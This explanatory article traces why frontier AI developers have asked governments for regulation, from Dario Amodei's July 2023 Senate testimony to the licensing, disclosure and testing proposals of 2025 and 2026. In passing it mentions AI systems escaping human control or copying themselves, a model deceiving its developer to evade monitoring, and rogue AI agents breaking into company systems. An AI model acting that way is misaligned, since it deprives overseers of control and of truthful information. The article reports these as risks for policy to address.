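# Why frontier AI developers ask to be regulated: Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate proposal, later calls, and how governments answered

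## What it means for an AI company to ask for regulation

Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly asked governments to regulate the systems their companies build. Sam Altman of OpenAI did so before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so before the same subcommittee in July. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all spoke in favor of limits on AI within hours of one another.

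Companies more often resist regulation, which costs money and slows products down, so AI companies' requests for it have met with both respect and suspicion. The requests are also vaguer than they sound, because "regulation" can mean anything from a published promise to a ban on selling a product without a permit. A company that asks for it may want to restrict its own conduct, restrict its competitors' conduct, or deal with fewer legislatures.

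### The companies and what they know

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model learns from a very broad range of text and other data, and the same model can then write software, translate a contract or help plan an experiment. People who write about policy usually add that the models may be dangerous. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to begin before anyone knows whether a particular model has such a capability, so the definition has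 to include models that may turn out to be harmless. It leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that only predicts how toxic a chemical is, even when those are dangerous. The group conceded that their wording was too loose for a statute and suggested the amount of computing used in training as a first rough marker.

Six companies appear throughout this history. OpenAI, which Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described it to the Senate as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded, is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Microsoft builds its own models under Mustafa Suleyman and rents out the data centres that other developers depend on. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook.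 Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok.

Few companies develop frontier AI because it is expensive. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms can build one. Two years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had described the cost as tens of millions.

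Those few firms also hold most of what a regulator would need to know. A car inspector can buy a car and crash it, but a new AI model stays on its developer's computers for months before release. Its abilities are discovered only through testing, and the developer decides who may test it. On 30 November 2026, for instance, the public learned from Anthropic that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

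Governments have been slow to build their own knowledge of AI. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that regulators could see little of what went on inside AI models and that most available information came from non-governmental groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan still wrote of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in 2025. So officials who want to write rules turn to the industry for facts, and often for ideas about the rules. For example, employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with academics and policy researchers, and included a note that their employers did not necessarily agree with it.

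This dependence risks regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. Anderljung and colleagues write that this usually happens when an agency has too few experts of its own and must accept the industry's account of what is possible and what is safe, which weakens its enforcement. Their proposed remedies include making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, rotating posts within the agency, and involving many different interest groups when the agency writes its rules.

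In arguments about AI, "regulatory capture" often has a looser meaning. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November 2026 proposals that because, he said, they impose fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" and small firms cannot. There is not yet an agency to capture in that case. Sacks objects that the rules would favour large companies from the first day, no matter who enforced them or how honestly.

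### From self-regulation to licensing

Forms of regulation differ in who writes the rule and in what happens to a company that breaks it.

Self-regulation, the mildest form of regulation, consists of rules that an industry or firm writes and enforces for itself, without legal compulsion. In the United States, for example, the film industry's own association issues film ratings, and no law obliges a studio to submit a film. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach stated levels of capability. A company can rewrite its own rules when it finds them inconvenient, and the main consequence is embarrassment. Companies can also regulate themselves jointly. Glenn (2023) records in *The need for AGI regulation* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a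 body for sharing safety practices, on the day after Amodei's Senate testimony.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often made at a government's request, that carries no legal penalty of its own. Food manufacturers in Britain, for example, have made such promises to health officials about the salt in bread and ready meals. If a company breaks its promise, ministers can say so publicly or threaten a law. Crowell's *The Future is Here* (2023) notes that the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments on AI in July 2023. On 29 September 2026, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves.

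Some industries answer to a regulator that the firms fund and the state supervises. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by brokerage firms and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body can have real power, since a broker it expels is shut out of the business. Google has proposed something similar for AI. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes its plan for a Federal AI Regulation Organization, to which a developer would certify its own compliance before releasing a significantly more capable model.

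Disclosure laws require a company to publish information but let it decide how safe its product should be. A cereal maker, for example, may use as much sugar as it likes if the label gives the amount. AI disclosure laws require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report critical incidents. Anthropic supported such laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew precisely what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork while missing the real danger. Disclosure, he wrote, would meanwhile provide evidence for better rules.

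Required testing goes further, because a product can fail the test. Many countries require older cars to pass a yearly test at an approved garage to stay on the road. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei asks for qualified outsiders to test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers.

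Licensing, the strictest form of regulation in common use, makes an activity unlawful without prior permission from a public authority, as with driving. Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking as other examples, and they describe two kinds of licence for AI developers. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, so a company could develop a model but not sell it until the authority agreed. A development licence would apply earlier, just as the owner of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even to test it. The argument for the earlier licence is that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use their models internally long before customers see them. The group thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and warned of the burden on new entrants. In a 2023 policy paper, Microsoft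 asked for licences both for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them.

Required testing is easy to confuse with licensing once the testing authority can block a release. If the authority does nothing, a product that needs a licence stays off the market, while one that the authority merely has the power to block goes on sale. Amodei compares the regime he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, summarises the plan as an FAA for AI. But an airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, which is licensing. The essay's list of proposals is less definite and calls for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of a model after an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk.

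The milder forms can lead to the stricter ones. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to be insufficient alone but valuable as preparation, because it produces testers, standards and habits that a later law can use. But a promise or a mild rule can also persuade legislators that they don't need to do anything more. Which of these happens varies from one industry to another.

### Three requests that sound alike

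Much of the confusion about what AI companies want comes from treating three requests as one. A company may be asking governments to regulate it, to regulate everyone including it, or to replace many rules with one.

A company that wants to restrain itself seldom needs a government to do so, though "regulate us" is the version of the request that makes headlines. VandeHei and Allen's column on the statements of 30 November was headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" A company can instead sign contracts, publish its test results or let outsiders in. Anthropic did the last of these in the autumn of 2026, when it committed, without waiting for its rivals, to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly employee-like access.

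Amodei's request is to "regulate everyone, including us". Terry's (2026) *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* describes the latest appeal as one for rules on all frontier AI companies, and Amodei explains that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The company accepts a burden on condition that its competitors carry it too. That condition is reasonable, but it does not prove good faith, since a rule that applies equally to everyone may still burden some companies far more than others. It also matters which companies the rules would cover. Constantin compared the plans that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published in the summer of 2026 and found that all three aimed at the small class of most powerful models and that none wanted a broad crackdown.

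A request to "replace many rules with one" concerns which government makes the rules. American states can legislate on AI where Congress has not, so a developer may face different duties in California and New York. Companies that complain of a "patchwork" are often asking for federal preemption, in which national law overrides or forbids state law on the same subject. Whether this leads to more regulation or less depends on what the national law contains. A demanding law would raise the standard in most of the country, but a weak one could cancel stricter state laws, and one that only banned state legislation would put nothing in its place.

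The companies all talk of a national standard, but they differ on how it should affect state laws. Constantin reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all prefer American leadership through one body to a patchwork of state rules. Pielemeier and colleagues, who read the fuller policy documents, found that Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law at least matches its own proposal. OpenAI favours "reverse federalism", in which state laws serve as a bridge to a national standard and states keep the lead on subjects such as child safety and education. Google has taken no explicit position on preemption.

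A single bill can answer all three requests, and a company can support regulation in a speech while backing a bill that does little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, accused Anthropic of this in October over a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing federal bill, and feared it would block stronger rules later.

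### The requests from 2023 to 2026

Altman testified on 16 May 2023. Amodei testified on 25 July and called for testing of the most powerful systems. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio appeared at the same hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). Later proposals were lighter. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to file safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and in 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure laws. Amodei's essay of June 2026 returned to heavier requests. By mid-July Hassabis and Altman had also published plans, and later that month about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition for regulation, according to Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called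 for a slower pace of development, and the White House accord followed on 29 September. On 30 November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, should become relative to people. By then legislation in the United States had largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), though the Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

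This record has two competing explanations. One is that each company would like to be more careful but would fall behind its rivals if it slowed down alone, a collective-action problem that only a rule binding all of them can solve. The other is that the companies seek commercial advantage, because rules that they help to write and can easily afford to follow will hold back smaller competitors and head off harsher laws.

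A person can largely believe both views. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees wholeheartedly with Amodei that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Sincerity is hard to observe from outside. It is much easier to check what the companies asked for, what they did when legislators produced a draft, and what became law. What do these requests show, and what have they produced?

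## Amodei's proposal to the Senate in July 2023

Dario Amodei gave the Senate subcommittee six pages of written testimony on 25 July 2023 and answered questions about it that afternoon. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted to write enforceable laws, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

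Amodei opened his testimony by addressing why anyone should build AI if it is so dangerous. He gave three reasons. If people can manage the risks, the benefits for medicine, energy and education will be very large. If the United States gives up the technology, its adversaries will develop it instead. And defences against powerful AI often depend on powerful AI, so a company at the frontier can build those defences and see dangers early. He was therefore asking for conditions on building AI rather than a halt. His worry about adversaries also explains why his recommendations start with computer chips.

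### How fast he expected AI to improve

Amodei told the senators that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was advancing. He proposed a rough measure of a system's power, calculated by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

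He called the combined rate "staggering" but did not calculate it. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.41, each year, so his figures give the following range.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, growth per year | 2 | 5 |
| Chip speed, growth per year | 1.41 | 2 |
| Algorithms, growth per year | 2 | 2 |
| All three multiplied, one year | 5.7 | 20 |
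| Two years | 32 | 400 |
| Three years | 181 | 8,000 |

In the slow case, developers need about three and a half years to make the progress they make in two years in the fast case. The calculation also measures only what goes into a model. A model with 400 times as much effective computing is not 400 times better at chemistry, and nobody can use the table to predict when it will learn a particular skill. But even the slow case supports Amodei's advice to legislators to write rules for the technology of two or three years ahead, because a law designed around the chatbots of 2023 could be out of date soon after it passed.

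### Why he stressed the risks two to three years away

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks already existed or were about to, and included bias, invasion of privacy, copyright disputes, factual errors and propaganda. He expected the medium-term risks in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction. It might also shift the balance of power between nations. The long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own in the world. People might fail to control these systems, which at the extreme could threaten humanity. He noted that unemployment did not fit neatly into any one period.

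Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks because they were both severe and urgent. Short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress already had proposals to address them. He took the long-term risks seriously but thought they were too abstract to legislate about directly. He advised working on the nearer dangers and treating that work as practice for the long-term ones.

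Amodei's main example was the misuse of biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help someone do this. He described the findings only in general terms and offered senators a private briefing. He said that some steps in causing harm with biology require specialist knowledge that people cannot find through Google or in textbooks, which protects the public. The AI systems of 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. If the trend continued for two or three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI systems would supply all of it unless developers added safeguards. Many more people would then be capable of a large-scale attack.

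Outsiders could not check this evidence, because Anthropic had run the study and Amodei gave the public no numbers and no account of the method. The secrecy was reasonable, since a detailed account might help an attacker, but it left the senators relying on the word of a company that sells AI. They also had some independent evidence from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. His written testimony, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), cited an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots gave worrying help with the same subject.

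### The three recommendations

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the chips themselves and the finished models on a company's servers. He wanted to keep the American lead and keep the technology away from "bad actors". Most of the burden would fall on chip makers and foreign buyers, but part would fall on Anthropic. Anyone who copies a trained model's files has the model, so Amodei wanted the law to hold frontier developers to strict cybersecurity standards.

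He then asked for a "testing and auditing regime". New models would have to pass safety tests before release and at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could catch a dangerous ability before taking the model further. At the hearing he added that the testers should include outside organisations and national security experts in government. The tests would give priority to national security threats, such as the misuse of biology, and could later cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety, copyright and a system's ability to escape human control. The White House commitments already bound some companies to such testing. Amodei wanted Congress to require every developer to run the tests and, more importantly, to pass them. He did not settle which models the regime would cover. He recommended it for "new and more powerful models" but a few lines later wrote of mandating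 the tests "for all models", and he proposed no threshold.

Finally, Amodei asked for public money to measure AI systems. He wrote that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" and that developers could not easily discover everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, oversee the work. He also supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public facility that could fund research on testing independently of any company.

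Amodei presented the three requests as a single plan. Chip controls would hold back foreign competitors, giving the United States "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies. If Congress adopted the tests without the chip controls, American companies would slow down while others caught up. He told the senators that without research on measurement, the whole system would be "a rubber stamp".

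In his testimony, Amodei also conceded, unusually for a chief executive, that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" because developers found AI hard to control even when they tried. He wrote that this slowdown "may be a necessary outcome", but hoped companies would instead race to be the first to meet the standards. His admission that the proposal could delay Anthropic's own products is some evidence of sincerity. An offer to slow down alone would have been stronger evidence, since under his plan Anthropic's competitors would face the same tests.

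### Cars and aircraft

Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if they are badly designed. He repeated the comparison at the end of the hearing and said the country needed people who could look at each machine and judge its dangers. A buyer cannot tell whether an aircraft is safe by sitting in it, and he said that a person chatting with an AI system cannot easily tell whether it is dangerous either.

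The United States regulates cars and airliners differently, however. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks some of them afterwards and can order a recall. Amodei's proposal that AI models must pass tests before release is closer to the certification that airliners need.

Aircraft inspectors also know far more about their subject than AI testers do. They have a century of crashes to learn from, and engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break. Amodei acknowledged this gap when Blumenthal asked him about testers' qualifications. He asked the senators to imagine regulating aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, when nobody knew much about why they crashed, and said the law should be updated as knowledge grew. Even so, he wanted AI to require the kind of approval that modern aircraft need.

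### What the senators asked

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, began by asking about Anthropic's ownership. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in the company for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that this was broadly correct. Amodei said that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware. When Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine, Amodei said only that it was not happening at present. Hawley called the control of AI by a handful of companies a "huge, huge problem". The testimony did not address this concern, which safety tests would not resolve, since a model that passes them all can still add to its owner's power.

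Hawley also asked where chips come from. Amodei named TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and agreed that the world's dependence on Taiwan was a concern. When Hawley suggested restricting components made in China, Amodei said he knew little about that and worried more about American products ending up in the wrong places. He added that moving chip factories to the United States would probably take five to seven years, while he expected the dangers in two to three.

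Blumenthal's questions drew out several measures that the written testimony had left out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows Amodei agreeing to each of them:

- **Recall.** Tests would probably pass a dangerous model at least once, Amodei said, so the government needed a way to withdraw or modify a model after release.
- **Incident reports.** Airlines must report accidents, but AI companies had no such duty. All three witnesses nodded when Blumenthal proposed one, and Amodei did not think it would hold back innovation.
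- **Qualified testers.** Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's use of graduate students. Amodei endorsed a high standard of expertise but thought it more important that the government could revise a test once it proved unreliable.

At the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei chose the tests. He was "very agnostic" about whether a new or existing agency ran them, but he wanted them in place by 2025 or 2026 and warned that otherwise "we're going to have a really bad time".

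### Where Russell and Bengio went further

Both academics wanted more state control than Amodei had requested. Russell asked for a new federal agency, licences for AI providers, and a register of their hardware, their software and possibly their largest training runs. He did not think this especially burdensome, because a restaurant needs about ten permits to open, he wrote, and some 50,000 open in the United States every year. He also wanted companies to show that a system met the safety criteria before they could sell it, and accepted that this might not be possible.

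Russell also admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that might threaten human existence, so he proposed listing forbidden behaviours. A system would not be allowed to copy itself, break into other computers, help terrorists make biological weapons or defame a real person, for example. The government would remove any system that broke these rules from the market, perhaps with a fine. Every provider would also need a reliable way to switch off its system and all copies of it. A company that could not sell its product until it had fixed the fault would have a strong reason to learn how the product worked, and Russell thought this would direct more money to safety research than any agency could. Regulators would not have to predict which systems were dangerous, but they would act only after the harm. The proposal would also have been drastic in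 2023. ChatGPT had already falsely accused real people of crimes, so under a strict reading OpenAI would have had to withdraw it.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, proposed the heaviest controls. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he asked for closer scrutiny than governments apply to drugs, transport or nuclear power, with criminal penalties for developing or releasing systems with dangerous abilities. Companies and individuals would need licences to work with highly capable models, and developers would have to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. Only licence holders could obtain the code and files of the most capable models. Bengio saw that this might concentrate power in a few licensed corporations, so he wanted a substantial share of licences to go to organisations with a duty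 to spread the benefits. He also wanted an international treaty and a United Nations agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He said the right regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100, but did not explain the calculation.

Amodei was therefore the most moderate of the three witnesses, but the other two, academics with no AI company to run, agreed with him about the danger. Their agreement weakens the suspicion that he invented the danger for commercial reasons. He may still have chosen his remedy for those reasons, since he preferred tests that a well-funded laboratory could expect to pass and did not ask for the licences that both academics wanted.

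### Problems the testimony left open

Amodei wrote that models should pass "according to certain standards" but did not say who would set them. NIST was a natural choice to measure AI systems, but it does not normally approve products or punish companies. Scientists might establish how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but somebody must still decide how much help is too much, and that is a political judgement. Nuclear regulators have set a limit of this kind. Russell recalled at the hearing that they once required designers to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the figure has since risen to 10 million years. No comparable figure existed for AI, and officials would have needed the companies' help to choose one.

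Another difficulty is that immature tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, the model may be safe, or they may have asked the wrong questions. A false pass could do more harm than no test, since customers and officials would rely on it. Amodei proposed funding better measurement, continuing to revise the tests, and recalling models that turned out to be dangerous.

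A recall works only while the company controls its model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained files, and anyone can download, copy and alter them. Amodei explained at the hearing that a company running a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block a user or change the model, but loses these powers once it publishes the files. He thought the open models of 2023 posed limited risks but that the trend was "very dangerous". His tests would have applied to an open model before release, but he proposed no stricter standard for one, even though a mistaken release could not be reversed. He left it to advocates of open release to find safeguards that users could not remove.

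Amodei did not ask for the licensing that Sam Altman had requested before the same subcommittee in May. His plan required models to pass tests before release, which comes close to licensing each model, but it gave nobody the power to bar a careless company from the business.

Amodei does not discuss liability (who pays when an AI system causes harm) in his testimony either. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies, and Blumenthal argued that private lawsuits were a good check on regulatory capture. Russell compared releasing a dangerous open model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, where a warning on the packet would not excuse the seller. Liability also does not require a pass mark to be set in advance, so it could substitute for tests while they are poor, although a lawsuit is little use after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company.

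### What became of the proposal

Governments have gone furthest on the supply chain. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a gap that Amodei's list had not mentioned, which let Chinese companies use American chips without importing them by renting time on them in other countries. The department's export-control office announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers with American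 headquarters. It took effect on 19 November, as President Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). The rule covers hardware but not the models that companies like Amodei's keep on their servers, for which he had also wanted binding security standards.

Compulsory testing has made much less progress. After the hearing, senators circulated a framework for a bill with a licensing regime and an independent oversight body, according to a transcript in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I*. Three years later, federal testing was still voluntary. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework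 for the tests. The framework covers models' hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

Wang (2026) found in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The document was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So the public could not tell whether the tests had a pass mark or who had set it.

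NIST received part of the role Amodei had suggested. In July 2026 it introduced a platform that uses data unavailable elsewhere to grade AI models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) describes in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But no federal law makes a model's release depend on its grade. The science of testing AI models also remains weak. Amodei called it an infant science in 2023, and in September 2026 the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) still concluded that frontier AI was exposing the limits of existing tests.

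The two-to-three-year period in Amodei's biology forecast ended in July 2026. The forecast is hard to judge because he predicted what AI could do if developers added no safeguards, and they did add them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The release came within a few months of his schedule, though "cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than he had predicted.

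On 10 September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. These cases also support Amodei's claim that AI had become useful for dangerous work in biology. They are weaker evidence for his larger fear, that AI would give this ability to people without training, because the users were already scientists. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder counted five cases and discussed whether they amounted to a weapons programme. She also pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails against such use.

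## What the companies have asked governments to require

The tests Amodei requested in July 2023 were one of many proposals. Between May 2023 and the end of 2026, leading AI companies asked governments for licences, compulsory disclosure, an industry standards body, an international forum, and limits on how fast and how far AI may advance. Some companies changed their positions. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later its chief executive argued against government approval of new models.

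The companies usually explain their proposals by comparing AI to something familiar, such as aircraft or stockbroking. The proposed rules are often milder than the comparison suggests. The details specify which companies a rule would cover, what they would have to do, who would check that they did it, and what would happen if they didn't.

### Licences

Altman made the first of these requests on 16 May 2023, to the same Senate subcommittee that heard Amodei ten weeks later. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the agency's safety standards. The agency would test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the companies. Altman wanted these rules to spare small firms and open-source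 developers.

Losing a licence is a severe penalty because it shuts a company out of the business, but it is hard to decide who should need one. Altman told the senators that computing power would be the easiest measure to use, but suggested that it might be better to look at what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Developers discover those abilities only by building and testing a model, so a company might not know that it needed a licence until it had already built the model.

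Nine days later, Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed licences for AI models and data centres. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks at several checkpoints, and have insiders and outsiders test the model before release. Data centre operators would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. Microsoft also wanted emergency brakes on AI that controls electricity grids, water systems or traffic. Microsoft rents out data centres, so the rules would burden its own business, though it could bear them more easily than a small competitor could.

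Other large companies disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM testified beside Altman and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her approach, a company that used AI to choose between job applicants would face strict rules no matter who had built the model. Google told the US Commerce Department in June 2023 that it would rather have existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, with advice from NIST, than have a single new regulator do it.

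By 2025 OpenAI had moved away from licensing. That March it suggested to the White House that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. On 8 May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He asked for light federal rules.

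Altman's two positions are partly compatible, since licensing a company is different from approving each of its products. Competition had also become closer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, so a delay in Washington would do American companies more harm than it would have in 2023. But an agency that could withdraw a company's licence over its safety tests could also have delayed its products, and Altman had accepted that risk in 2023.

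### Disclosure

Anthropic also asked for less in these years than it had in July 2023. In October 2024 it published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months because AI was progressing so quickly. A year earlier, Anthropic's best model had solved about 2 percent of the problems in a test of real software engineering, and its newest model solved 49 percent. The company wanted every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and the results of its risk assessments, and it wanted governments to have some way to check that these were true. It also asked for incentives to improve safety practices, and for rules simple enough not to burden companies needlessly.

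Anthropic turned this into a specific proposal in July 2025. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its tests. Lying about compliance would be illegal, and employees who reported a lie would have legal protection. The rules would cover companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic later said it wanted to limit such rules to the largest developers to avoid burdening startups whose models posed little risk.

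A disclosure law lets each company set its own standard. A developer could promise to check for biological dangers with twenty multiple-choice questions, do so, publish the score and break no law. It would be punished for lying about the test, but not for using a poor one. Disclosure can still change behaviour, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare companies' precautions.

Amodei feared useless paperwork partly because of Anthropic's own experience. When the company set fixed safety requirements for its future models, those that barely mattered could take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the largest risks were left out. Congress may take years to correct such mistakes in a law, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy in weeks.

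### Required tests and the power to block a model

In June 2026 Amodei decided that disclosure was no longer enough. The eighteen months Anthropic had given governments in October 2024 had run out at the end of April. His main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that he thought it could help attackers disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. He wrote that governments might need harsher measures than he was proposing if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft.

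Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) gives a detailed plan, under which large developers would test their models for the four dangers that Amodei listed in his essay, from biological weapons to automated AI research. A developer would publish a report on these risks at least every six months and a separate document with each significantly more capable model. It would have fifteen days to tell the government about a critical incident, such as the theft of a model or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The developer would make a named executive accountable for its safety framework and certify each year that it had followed the framework.

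Within six months of the law's passing, each developer would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's conclusions. It would have to protect trade secrets and security information but could otherwise publish its concerns. A company that skipped the tests or failed to report an incident would face fines that increased with its worldwide revenue and with each repeat offence.

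Anthropic left the question of blocking models open and gave policymakers a menu. In its main option, a government agency could act in four situations:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

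The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use.

Unlike aircraft certification, which happens before a plane carries passengers, no part of the framework makes a new model wait for an outsider's approval. A developer publishes its test results when it releases a model, and the agency acts afterwards if it finds a violation. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before the agency acts, and the ban on further releases would apply to the company's next model. The difference from certification is smaller for models that a company uses internally before selling them, because the risk reports must cover any that are substantially riskier than its public ones.

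Anthropic also suggested several limits on the agency. Legislators could require it to go to court for every remedy and forbid it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. With both limits, an agency that believed a model was dangerous would have to wait for the company or an evaluator to reach the same conclusion and then for a judge to agree, although Anthropic allowed for temporary orders in an emergency. Anthropic wrote that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and return to the choice later. This is less demanding than the plan described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which said Amodei wanted an agency with the power to block a release "from Day 1".

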